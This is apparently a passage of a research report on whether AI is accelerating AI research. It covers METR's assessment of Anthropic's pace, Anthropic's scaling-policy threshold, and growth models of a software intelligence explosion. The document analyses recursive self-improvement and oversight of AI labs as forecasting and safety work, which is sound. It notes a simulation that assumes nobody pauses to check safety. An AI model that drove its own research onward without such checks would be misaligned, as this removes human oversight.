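None of these series is long and stable enough to extrapolate. Anthropic's record of code per person is the longest and goes back to 2021. It was flat for four years, and most of the growth came in the last three quarters. Code per person grew 2.3-fold in one quarter and 1.4-fold in the next. Another year at the slower rate would bring it to 29 times the old level, and a year at the faster rate would bring it to about 230 times. Even a reliable forecast of code output could be used to estimate the human share of research work only if the relation between code and research stayed the same, which is unlikely once people can no longer read most of the code.

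Anthropic's surveys of its own staff don't form a series either, because the model and the group of respondents changed between surveys. A usable series would need the same question, asked of a comparable group every few months, along with records of how researchers spend their time. Companies may already have better data than they publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors.

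Together, the published figures suggest that labour uplift at Anthropic was between 1.5 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Forecasters can use that range as a starting level, but they need other evidence to estimate the growth rate.

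## Checking whether AI has sped up a laboratory's overall progress

A labour uplift of 1.5 to 3 means that Anthropic's researchers got more work done. The company's models may not have improved faster, because extra experiments may have to wait for the same machines and extra code may go into products. A forecaster also needs to know the pace of progress, or how fast a laboratory's models gain capability compared with an earlier period. If the pace has risen, the forecaster has to work out how much of the rise AI caused, since more compute, more staff or one good discovery could also raise it.

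### Telling a faster pace from a jump

Analysts usually start by plotting leading models' scores on a capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, by date. They then fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. If scores rose by *g* points per year before the breakpoint and *h* points per year after it, the pace has changed by a factor of *h*/*g*.

One unusually good model can produce the same ratio without any lasting change. Suppose scores used to rise by 15 points a year, and a year after the breakpoint the best model is 30 points higher. Either the pace has doubled, or a single jump added 15 points and the old pace continued:

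| Points gained since the breakpoint | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace doubles | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| A jump of 15 points, then the old pace | 22.5 | 30 | 45 |

After one year the two cases look the same, so only models from other dates can tell them apart.

The estimated speedup also depends on where the breakpoint is placed. In April 2026, Anthropic calculated how much its own trend had steepened with Claude Mythos Preview. The rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, with the breakpoint at the next model, Opus 4.6. In the second calculation, the earlier rate covers years of progress, but the later rate covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

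Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a stricter test. It fits several kinds of curve to part of the data and checks how well each predicts the rest. This helps because a curve with a bend nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, even if the bend is only noise. Three of the four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes it to reasoning models, which arrived before AI agents were much use in research, so evidence of a real acceleration doesn't necessarily mean that AI caused it.

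### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders see only the models a company releases, which may be months behind the ones its researchers use. For its assessment of Anthropic, METR got access to internal records from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

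METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. But METR could date each model from the day most employees got access to it (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). This put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

METR measured capability with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

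| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising |

Anthropic made progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, or nearly two years' worth in one year. Most, but not all, of the METR team accepted the overall judgement, which draws partly on evidence that METR could not publish.

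The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. It covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Varying that assumption produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

That assumption matters because an index has no natural unit. Ten points near the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points near the bottom only if the benchmarks are spaced correctly. Suppose a laboratory gained 15 points in one year and 30 in the next, an apparent doubling of its pace. If the index exaggerates the distances between hard benchmarks by half, the second gain should have been 20 points, and the pace rose by a factor of about 1.3.

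METR had two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case comparing benchmark scores would understate its progress.

### How much of the acceleration METR attributes to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

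The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not its share of the research. If the pace has doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

The interviews suggest how AI could speed up progress while people remain in charge. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI.

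As mentioned earlier, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR listed what it saw but could not describe:

- important intermediate measures of progress
- estimates of algorithmic progress
- details of bottlenecks
- forecasts

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR wrote that the public now has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

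The missing evidence might not settle the question, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. One of the Anthropic researchers METR quotes preferred an explanation that had nothing to do with AI, but that explanation is redacted in the published text. Readers also can't check why METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, a finding that Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers significant.

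METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations. METR disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Halfway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

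### Other explanations for the rise

Mythos Preview belongs to a new and more capable class of models than the Opus series, so it may have caused a single jump in the trend. In April, Anthropic put it 5.8 points above the old trend. Opus 4.7, which came out days later, was 1.0 point above, within the margin of error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos followed by the old pace. But the unreleased models that METR added kept improving too fast to fit that pattern. Including the most recent ones raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

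A jump and a faster pace could also have happened together. The LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) refits METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it. The new slope is 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the use of Mythos is assumed to take ten weeks to affect later models. These fits leave out the smaller Sonnet models and use very few data points, but they suggest that a jump explains only part of the rise.

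METR's statement about training compute seems to rule out a larger training run as the cause of a jump. dprkay finds this hard to reconcile with how much better Mythos Preview was than Opus 4.7. Mythos may have been on the usual trend for training compute and Opus 4.7 well below it. Anthropic hasn't published the figures needed to check this.

Anthropic's acceleration may instead be the delayed effect of training models to reason on a large scale, which had already sped up progress at OpenAI. In a post in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), written after METR's assessment appeared, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist points out that the best scores in the industry began rising about twice as fast in 2024 because of OpenAI's reasoning models. Anthropic's own scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company therefore had one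 doubling, and nobody attributed OpenAI's to coding agents.

This would explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. It also fits METR's warning that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. It is a less convincing explanation for the whole year, because METR thinks the causes changed between late 2025 and October 2026. METR's reasons for thinking so are redacted.

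Random error is another problem. Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 134.3 on its public index, with a range from 129.9 to 138.7. An error of four points equals more than three months of progress at 15 points a year. Averaging over many models reduces such errors, but few models have come out since October 2025. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, so fewer questions can distinguish the newest models.

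Tuning models to benchmarks raises their scores, but it changes the measured pace only if developers start doing more of it. A laboratory that always gained 10% extra from tuning would have the same ratio between its new and old slopes as it would without tuning. dprkay raises the possibility that the people who build benchmarks and the people who train models react to each other in a way that tends to produce straight lines.

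METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which have clear answers that a program can check. In its November 2026 update, METR found that models were much weaker on tasks that need judgement. Progress on those tasks may not have sped up at all. That would matter a lot for a forecast, since researchers spend much of their remaining time choosing what to try and deciding what the results mean.

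### METR's review of the August risk report

The size of the speed-up has consequences for Anthropic under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The version in force since July 2026 includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause.

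Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The private version, which METR could also read, was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup just below twofold, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true speedup was more than twofold.

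METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". METR agreed in its review that the risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

This was a milder criticism than METR had made of the February report. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected that report's conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. By August, Anthropic's tests of research tasks had become too easy to be informative. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence. The argument therefore depends more on measurements of pace than it did before.

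The estimates are not precise enough to test a threshold of exactly 2, since 1.97 falls within an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered. If Anthropic had a slow stretch in 2025, the policy's baseline would be higher than METR's and the ratio lower. Cotra nevertheless thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, and the company has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

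### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in its own data and didn't find it. The company said in October 2026, according to Decrypt, that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

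The two results may conflict less than they appear to. The companies use different indexes, and neither has published enough data for outsiders to repeat the analysis. A moderate acceleration is also hard to detect early on. If an index normally rises by 15 points a year and the pace becomes 1.3 times as fast, the index will be only a little over 2 points higher after six months than it would have been otherwise, which is well within the error on a single model's score. Google DeepMind's result is therefore better evidence against a doubling than against a smaller speed-up.

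The company's position has since become less clear. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind had called recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. He gave no measurement of pace with the remark, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. For example, four releases that gain 3 points each bring the same progress as one release that gains 12.

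### Working back from pace to labour

If AI has doubled a laboratory's overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, because their work is only one of the inputs. Forecasters can estimate the researchers' speedup from the overall pace in two steps.

The first step goes from overall progress to software progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so the doublings from each add up. Suppose each used to contribute one doubling a year, for a total of two. If the total rises to four and compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three, so software progress must be 3 times as fast. More generally, if software used to supply a share *s* of progress, and the overall pace rises by a factor *P* while compute grows as before, then

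software pace = 1 + (*P* − 1) / *s*.

The second step converts software progress into labour, using the production function introduced earlier. With an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, research output is the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. If experiment compute stays on its usual path, tripling the output requires 3² = 9 times the labour.

| Overall pace | Software pace | Labour uplift |
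|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| 1.4× | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| 1.9× | 2.8× | 7.8× |
| 2× | 3× | 9× |
| 3× | 5× | 25× |

The table's figures are based on the assumptions that software accounts for half of progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration. A small difference in pace implies a large difference in labour, so METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for pace corresponds to labour uplifts of 4 to 21.

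The required uplift depends about as much on the assumptions. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and software efficiency 3-fold, software supplies about 41% of the doublings, and doubling the pace requires a 12-fold uplift in labour. If software efficiency grows 10-fold, its share is 59% and the required uplift falls to about 7-fold. Giving compute two thirds of the weight in research, instead of half, raises the required uplift from 9-fold to 27-fold.

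In April, Anthropic gave a much higher estimate of the uplift needed for AI assistance to double overall progress. It estimated about 40, roughly ten times the uplift of 4 that its staff had reported. If software supplies half of progress, this would mean that compute has about 70% of the weight.

A lower elasticity of substitution also increases the labour required. With equal weights, tripling software progress takes about 12 times the labour at an elasticity of 0.83 and 26 times at 0.7. At 0.5, tripling is impossible, because even unlimited labour could only double research output. If AI labour had doubled a laboratory's overall pace, that would therefore be evidence against such a low elasticity.

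Attributing a fifth of the acceleration to other causes cuts the estimated uplift from AI almost in half. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, the overall pace would have risen to 1.2 times its earlier level without AI. When software supplies half of progress, that requires software progress 1.4 times as fast as before, perhaps because of hiring or a change in training methods. AI then accounts for only the rise in software progress from 1.4 to 3, a factor of about 2.1, which takes 4.6 times the labour.

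### Cotra's estimate of about 10

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence, followed the same steps. Cotra estimated that software progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. The lower figure applies if software supplied two thirds of past progress. Because METR was unsure about both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it, Cotra widened the range to 2 to 3. Squaring this gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

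Cotra then raised the estimate to about 10 because ideas get harder to find. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in compute made up for the increasing difficulty, and the pace stayed roughly constant. A laboratory that moves faster uses up the easy ideas sooner but can't hire any faster than before, so AI has to make up the difference.

As an invented example, suppose each normal year's worth of software progress makes the next year's worth take 1.4 times as much labour, and hiring usually covers the increase. A laboratory that runs at 3 times the normal pace for six months makes a year and a half of progress, which is a year more than its hiring has covered. If it needed an uplift of 9 at the start, it now needs 9 × 1.4 ≈ 13 to maintain that pace.

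Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. They could think, read, talk and write code ten times as fast. This differs from having ten times the staff, and Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

Cotra notes that 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls in October, employees voting with emoji reactions said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Earlier self-reports were probably too high, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

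Timing is a bigger problem for Cotra's estimate. A better research tool takes months to affect the scores of new models, because people have to learn to use it and the new models have to be trained. dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, take 3 to 6 months longer to show up than improvements to post-training. The acceleration METR measured therefore reflects the help researchers had in late 2025 and the first half of 2026, as well as more recent help. An uplift of 1.5 to 3, the range for the first half of 2026, would have raised the overall pace by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.4. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a similar factor for the year, between 1.15 and 1.3.

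Other causes may therefore have produced part of the measured rise, as METR believes happened in late 2025, and AI's contribution may have grown later. dprkay similarly guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached about 2 times.

The staff polls give a rough check on this. The typical answer tripled, from 4 in March to 12 in October. If employees exaggerated by the same factor both times, the true uplift also tripled. It would have reached 4.5 by October if it started at Redwood Research's figure of 1.5, or 7.5 if it started at Kwa's 2.5. With equal weights and software accounting for half of progress, those uplifts imply an overall pace of 1.6 to 1.9 times the old one. However, the two polls covered different models, and nobody knows whether the exaggeration stayed the same.

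## Modelling the feedback once people no longer limit research

A laboratory whose researchers become ten times as productive makes faster progress, but its pace still depends on how many people it can hire. If AI did all the research, the amount of research labour would depend on the software, because more efficient software lets the same machines run more AI researchers. Those researchers would then improve the software further. Progress could keep accelerating without any hiring or new chips, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion, or it could slow down as ideas got harder to find.

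### More researchers against harder ideas

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates both outcomes with an imaginary laboratory. The laboratory starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same machines can run two AI researchers.

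Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers. Two researchers need three months to write them. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in 4.5 months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress fizzles out.

If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. These times add up to 8 months, at which point efficiency would be infinite, so the pattern must end before then.

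Ideas get harder to find whether progress accelerates or slows. Each doubling also doubles the workforce, so progress accelerates if the next doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slows if it takes more.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives a historical example of accelerating growth. More people grew more food and also thought of better ways to farm, so each doubling of the world's population tended to come sooner than the last. The doubling that began in the year 0 took about 1,100 years, and the one that began in 1960 took 40. Davidson and colleagues expect any such acceleration to be part of an S-shaped curve, which flattens as the system approaches a limit.

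### The growth equation

Economists often describe technological progress with an equation of this form:

*g* = *c* · *R*^*λ* / *S*^*β*

Here *g* is the growth rate of software efficiency, *S* is its current level, *R* is the research effort that labour and experiment compute produce together, and *c* is a constant. The exponents describe two obstacles:

- *λ* is for crowding among researchers who work in parallel. At 0.6, doubling the research effort makes progress only 2^0.6 ≈ 1.5 times as fast, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work.
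- *β* is for ideas getting harder to find. At 0.5, each doubling of efficiency divides the growth rate by 2^0.5 ≈ 1.4 if effort stays the same.

While people do the research, effort grows as laboratories hire. Efficiency grows steadily if the extra effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In that case, efficiency doubles *λ*/*β* times for each doubling of effort. The ratio *λ*/*β* is called the returns to software research, *r*. When effort grows steadily, cumulative effort doubles as often as current effort, so *r* is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

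Once AI does all the research, labour is proportional to *S*. Leaving experiment compute aside for the moment, effort is proportional to *S* too, so the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(*λ* − *β*). Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by

2^(*λ* − *β*) = 2^(*λ* · (1 − 1/*r*)).

With a crowding exponent of 0.6 and *r* = 1.2, this is 2^0.1 ≈ 1.07, so growth quickens by about 7% with each doubling. At *r* = 0.8 it is 2^(−0.15) ≈ 0.90, so growth slows by about 10%. If the first doubling takes one month, the number of doublings is:

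| | Change in growth rate per doubling | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour fixed (*β* = 0.5) | −29% | 3.6 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| AI labour, *r* = 0.8 | −10% | 4.9 | 8.1 | 12.4 |
| AI labour, *r* = 1 | 0% | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AI labour, *r* = 1.2 | +7% | 7.4 | 23.5 | Infinite after 15 months |

The three values of *r* give fairly similar results for the first few months and very different ones later. After a year, software is about 270 times as efficient at *r* = 0.8 and 12 million times as efficient at *r* = 1.2. Even a 270-fold gain in a year is far faster than today's software progress, so with *r* below 1, progress would still be fast at first and then slow down.

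### How limited compute changes the conditions

Bringing experiment compute back in makes acceleration harder. Whitfill and Wu worked out when growth keeps accelerating if experiment compute stays fixed, and the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. With *r* = *λ*/*β* and *a* as the weight of compute, their conditions are:

| Elasticity | Effect of ever more AI labour | Condition for lasting acceleration |
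|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Effort eventually grows in proportion to labour | *r* > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Each doubling of labour multiplies effort by 2^(1 − *a*) | *r* > 1/(1 − *a*) |
| Below 1 | Effort approaches a ceiling | *β* < 0 |

If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, labour can eventually replace experiments, so the growth rate again depends on *S*^(*λ* − *β*). If it is exactly 1, labour's contribution is weighted by its share, 1 − *a*, and the exponent becomes (1 − *a*)*λ* − *β*. For growth to accelerate in that case, *r* must exceed 2 if labour and compute have equal weights, and 3 if compute has two thirds of the weight.

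When the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing. Growth then slows as ideas get harder to find, unless *β* is negative, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative *β* implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced accelerating progress without AI.

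Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume an elasticity of exactly 1. They include labour's share in their definition of *r*, so *r* = (1 − *a*)*λ*/*β* and the threshold is again 1. Their middle values of 0.5 for labour's share, 0.6 for *λ* and 0.25 for *β* give *r* = 1.2. Growth then quickens by 3.5% per doubling of software, half as much as in the example above, because labour supplies only half of the effort.

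A slightly lower elasticity would soon end this acceleration. If the elasticity were 0.83 and the starting values were the same, AI labour's share of the weight would shrink as AI labour grew, and growth would start to slow once labour had increased about fivefold. For some time after that, research would still be faster than before automation.

### Estimating r from past progress

Forecasters can estimate *r* before AI takes over research by comparing how many times software efficiency and the number of researchers have doubled. If efficiency doubled seven times while the number of researchers doubled five times, *r* is 1.4.

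That is the central estimate for image recognition, which Eth and Davidson take from Epoch AI, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning under constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson also roughly estimated an *r* of around 4 for algorithms in general, because the typical algorithm improved by 28% a year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year.

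These figures cover only efficiency. Eth and Davidson think better capabilities and post-training could each as much as double *r*, and they estimate a range of 1 to 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because the estimates come from a period when researchers had more compute every year.

Davidson and Houlden adjust the image-recognition figure step by step:

| Adjustment | Resulting *r* |
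|---|---|
| Starting estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also gives more capable researchers (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines that suit new algorithms (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Earlier AI has already found some of the easier improvements (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6. Every step involves judgement, and small changes matter because the result is close to 1. For the doubling in the second row, Davidson and Houlden combined a figure of about 1.7 from small machine learning experiments with one of about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using only the 1.7 figure and leaving the other steps unchanged gives a final *r* of about 1.0.

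Newer estimates are similar. Ho and Whitfill obtained 1.26 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models, according to Tadepalli's comparison of published values. The range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1, but the estimate doesn't include the deductions for fixed compute.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate about a 50% chance that the software feedback alone would accelerate. Their estimate rises to about 75% if AI also improves chip designs, and to 90% if AI and robots build the chips as well. In their model, the values of *r* for the separate feedback loops add up. A forecast that holds compute fixed therefore leaves out two further sources of acceleration, though building chip factories takes much longer than changing software.

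### The initial jump and the limits of software

Davidson and Houlden begin their simulation when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast. This is the same 900-fold increase in labour that Forethought's interviewees considered. The simulation assumes that nobody pauses the research to understand new systems or check that they are safe.

One of Davidson and Houlden's methods for estimating the initial speed-up treats copies and speed separately. Extra copies get in one another's way, so having 30 times as many makes progress 30^(0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 2.8 times as fast. Faster thinking doesn't have this problem, so thinking 30 times as fast makes progress 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5 times as fast. The two effects together make software progress about 15 times as fast. Estimates based on researchers' answers ranged from 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose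 a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

How far software can improve is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first such AI takes 10^28 calculations, whereas a human brain may perform about 10^24 in 30 years of learning. This leaves room for a 10,000-fold gain before AI learns as efficiently as people do, though they allow for anything from 100-fold to a million-fold.

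Software could also learn more efficiently than the brain. It could train on far more material than anyone can read in a lifetime, use learning methods that biology can't, and pass information directly between copies. Davidson and Houlden's guesses for these gains added up to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. They cut the upper end to 10 because 14 seemed extreme and they might have counted some gains twice. The total distance is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

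In their model, *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit, so a distant limit doesn't guarantee a long acceleration. If *r* starts at 1.2, it reaches 1 after a sixth of the distance. With a limit 11 orders of magnitude away, acceleration ends once efficiency has risen about 70-fold, and most of the remaining gains come while growth is slowing.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different inputs. In about 60% of the runs, AI made at least three years' worth of progress at recent rates within one year, and in about 20% it made at least ten. These years of progress include the usual gains from growing compute. Since the model holds compute fixed, software has to make six years' worth of its usual progress to match three years of overall progress.

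### Separating efficiency from capability

The models so far treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model of October 2026 divides research into tasks instead. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks per unit of compute. Lasting acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the overall pace, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, an AI workforce of the same size has to cover more tasks.

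Each has its own version of *r*. For efficiency, Tadepalli's pooled rate of 2.5× a year equals 1.33 doublings a year, while the number of staff at the leading laboratories doubled about 1.24 times a year. The ratio of the two, *r*, is 1.07, just above the threshold.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. The lengths of METR's tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that remains for people. As people's share of the work shrinks, it delays the rest of the research less. These inputs give capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

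Tadepalli then varied all the inputs at random within their plausible ranges:

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both fast enough, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only capability fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency fast enough | 7% |
| Neither fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too weak. The firmer result is that efficiency is usually the tighter constraint.

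Even that depends on a small sample of tasks. The 60% figure comes from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, whereas real research projects can last months. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour reduces the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring. If people keep doing the tasks that need judgement, even the short ones, longer time horizons will overstate how much of the research AI can take over.

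The efficiency result is sensitive to how Tadepalli counts research input. Including experiment compute lowers the ratio from 1.07 to 0.8. Counting research and engineering staff across the whole sector, whose number grew by only about 23% a year, raises it to 4.4. Counting only staff at the leading laboratories is a sensible middle choice, but the data don't show that they did all the research behind the measured progress.

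The model also doesn't include experiment compute as a limit, and AI never automates every research task in the model. If an AI has better research taste than any person, the model counts this only as greater efficiency at choosing experiments. The model therefore describes the approach to full automation better than what would happen afterwards.

### A tenfold pace within 18 months

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion, which they define as AI compressing years of progress into months or less. The paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Their definition is about speed, while Tadepalli's requires acceleration that sustains itself, so a large initial jump that later fades could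 meet only the first.

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation if the only thing slowing it were that new ideas get harder to find. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so each doubling of software makes growth 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31 times as fast. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth at today's pace takes five weeks.

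A *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the research effort more than doubles the pace, which is the opposite of crowding. With *λ* = 0.6 and the same *r* of about 1.39, reaching a tenfold pace takes about 37 months instead of 17. An initial jump from automation would shorten the time, but the calculation leaves it out and starts from today's pace. The 17-month figure therefore illustrates how the feedback works and isn't a reliable estimate.

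### When compute and labour grew together

Most estimates of *r* divide software progress by growth in the number of researchers, but those researchers also had more compute each year. Chan and colleagues warn that this makes *r* look too high for a future in which compute stays fixed.

An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose the number of researchers doubles, experiment compute quadruples, and software efficiency doubles 1.4 times. Counting only researchers gives *r* = 1.4. With an elasticity of 1 and equal weights on labour and compute, research effort has doubled 1.5 times, half a doubling from labour and one from compute. Each doubling of effort then brings 1.4/1.5 ≈ 0.93 doublings of efficiency. If compute stops growing, doubling the labour adds only half a doubling of effort, so the relevant *r* is about 0.47.

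No correction is needed if research depends on near-frontier experiments and the largest training run also quadrupled. The laboratory could then run no more of these experiments than before, so the extra compute didn't contribute to the measured progress, and *r* stays at 1.4. Davidson and Houlden give this argument for reducing *r* only from 4 to 3. The same history can therefore imply either fading or accelerating growth, depending on what kind of compute researchers need.

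### Training time and the size of experiments

The largest training runs can last three months or more. If each new generation of AI researchers took that long to train, software couldn't double every few days.

A laboratory could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. In Eth and Davidson's example, a laboratory with a 30-fold gain in efficiency could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still use ten times as much effective compute. A laboratory could also keep improving an existing model through post-training.

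Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles. Each time the pace doubles, one extra doubling of efficiency goes into shortening the training run. At *r* = 1.2 and *λ* = 0.6, leaving compute aside, the pace doubles after 11 doublings of software instead of 10. The adjustment barely changed their results. At least three years of progress occurred within one year in 57% of simulations, compared with 56% without the adjustment. But they assume that laboratories can always shorten training by using less compute, even though some steps have to happen one after another and chips can perform each step only so fast.

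As mentioned earlier, more efficient software doesn't allow more near-frontier experiments if the laboratory also uses it to make its frontier models more powerful.

Researchers can avoid this limit by learning more from small experiments. If an experiment with a thousandth of the compute of a frontier training run is just as informative, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, but predicting how a known design will scale is easier than finding out whether a new idea works. A one-off improvement wouldn't remove the limit, because useful experiments would have to keep getting smaller as the number of AI systems doing research grew.

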